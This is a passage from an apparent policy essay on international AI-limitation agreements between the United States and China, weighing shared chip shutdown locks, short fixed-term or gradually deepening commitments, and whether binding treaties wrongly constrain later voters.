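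Shared control would create serious new dangers. In a crisis over Taiwan, China could threaten to shut down computers that American hospitals and banks depended on, and the United States could threaten the same in return. A hacker might gain control of the shutdown switch. China fears backdoors in American technology, so it might find a deliberate one hard to accept, even if it had one too. A country planning to leave could also try to disable the locks in advance or stockpile chips without them.

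### Short agreements

As Huysmans and Crombez point out, governments can also get flexibility by making an agreement temporary. Limits on AI that lasted only one or two years would give each side less to lose if the other left, and both could see whether inspections worked before committing to more. A short agreement that ended in the middle of a presidential term might expire without an election taking place while it was in force.

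A short fixed-term agreement would need frequent renewal, and each renewal would give opponents another chance to end it. Finke warns that AI companies confident the agreement would expire could spend the pause preparing for rapid development. They might have data centres ready to start training the day after it ended, so the pause would achieve less than its length suggested. Automatic renewal would help, because opponents would have to act to end the agreement instead of just letting it lapse.

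Governments could also start with less demanding commitments. Scher and colleagues describe a possible path that begins with joint declarations and information sharing, then adds advance notice of large training runs, and only later sets binding limits. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 would be an early step on this path. China would lose little if a new president abandoned such a measure, but keeping it would also give China little evidence that the United States would honor more demanding commitments.

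### Binding later voters

One objection to all these remedies is that they are undemocratic. People who vote in 2032 should be able to reject a policy that a government chose in 2027, especially on a technology that could affect their jobs, health and security. They may also know much more about its dangers and benefits than that government did. If they elect a president who promised to end the limits, a treaty that prevents this would override their vote.

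The usual reply is that every treaty binds later voters to some extent, as do government debts and constitutions. A promise that lasted only as long as each new government agreed with it would give a partner almost nothing to rely on. Voters would also lose something, because their government could not exchange a lasting promise for one from China. Having no agreement can also bind later voters, if an AI race in 2027 does damage that nobody can undo by 2032.

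That reply justifies some binding, but not an unlimited amount. A year's notice only delays the voters' decision, whereas the certification clause in the draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict the country even after it had lawfully left. The draft provides for a review conference every three years, but any change would still need the Council's consensus, so China could veto a relaxation that American voters wanted. Scher and colleagues would presumably answer that a country has no right to endanger everyone else's lives, however its people vote. That is persuasive if superintelligence would be so dangerous, but much less so if the danger turns out to be small, and later voters may disagree with earlier ones about how large the danger is.

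Finke warns that a government is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little freedom. A democracy that could not leave openly might look for ways to cheat, and China might then face hidden violations instead of an announced exit.
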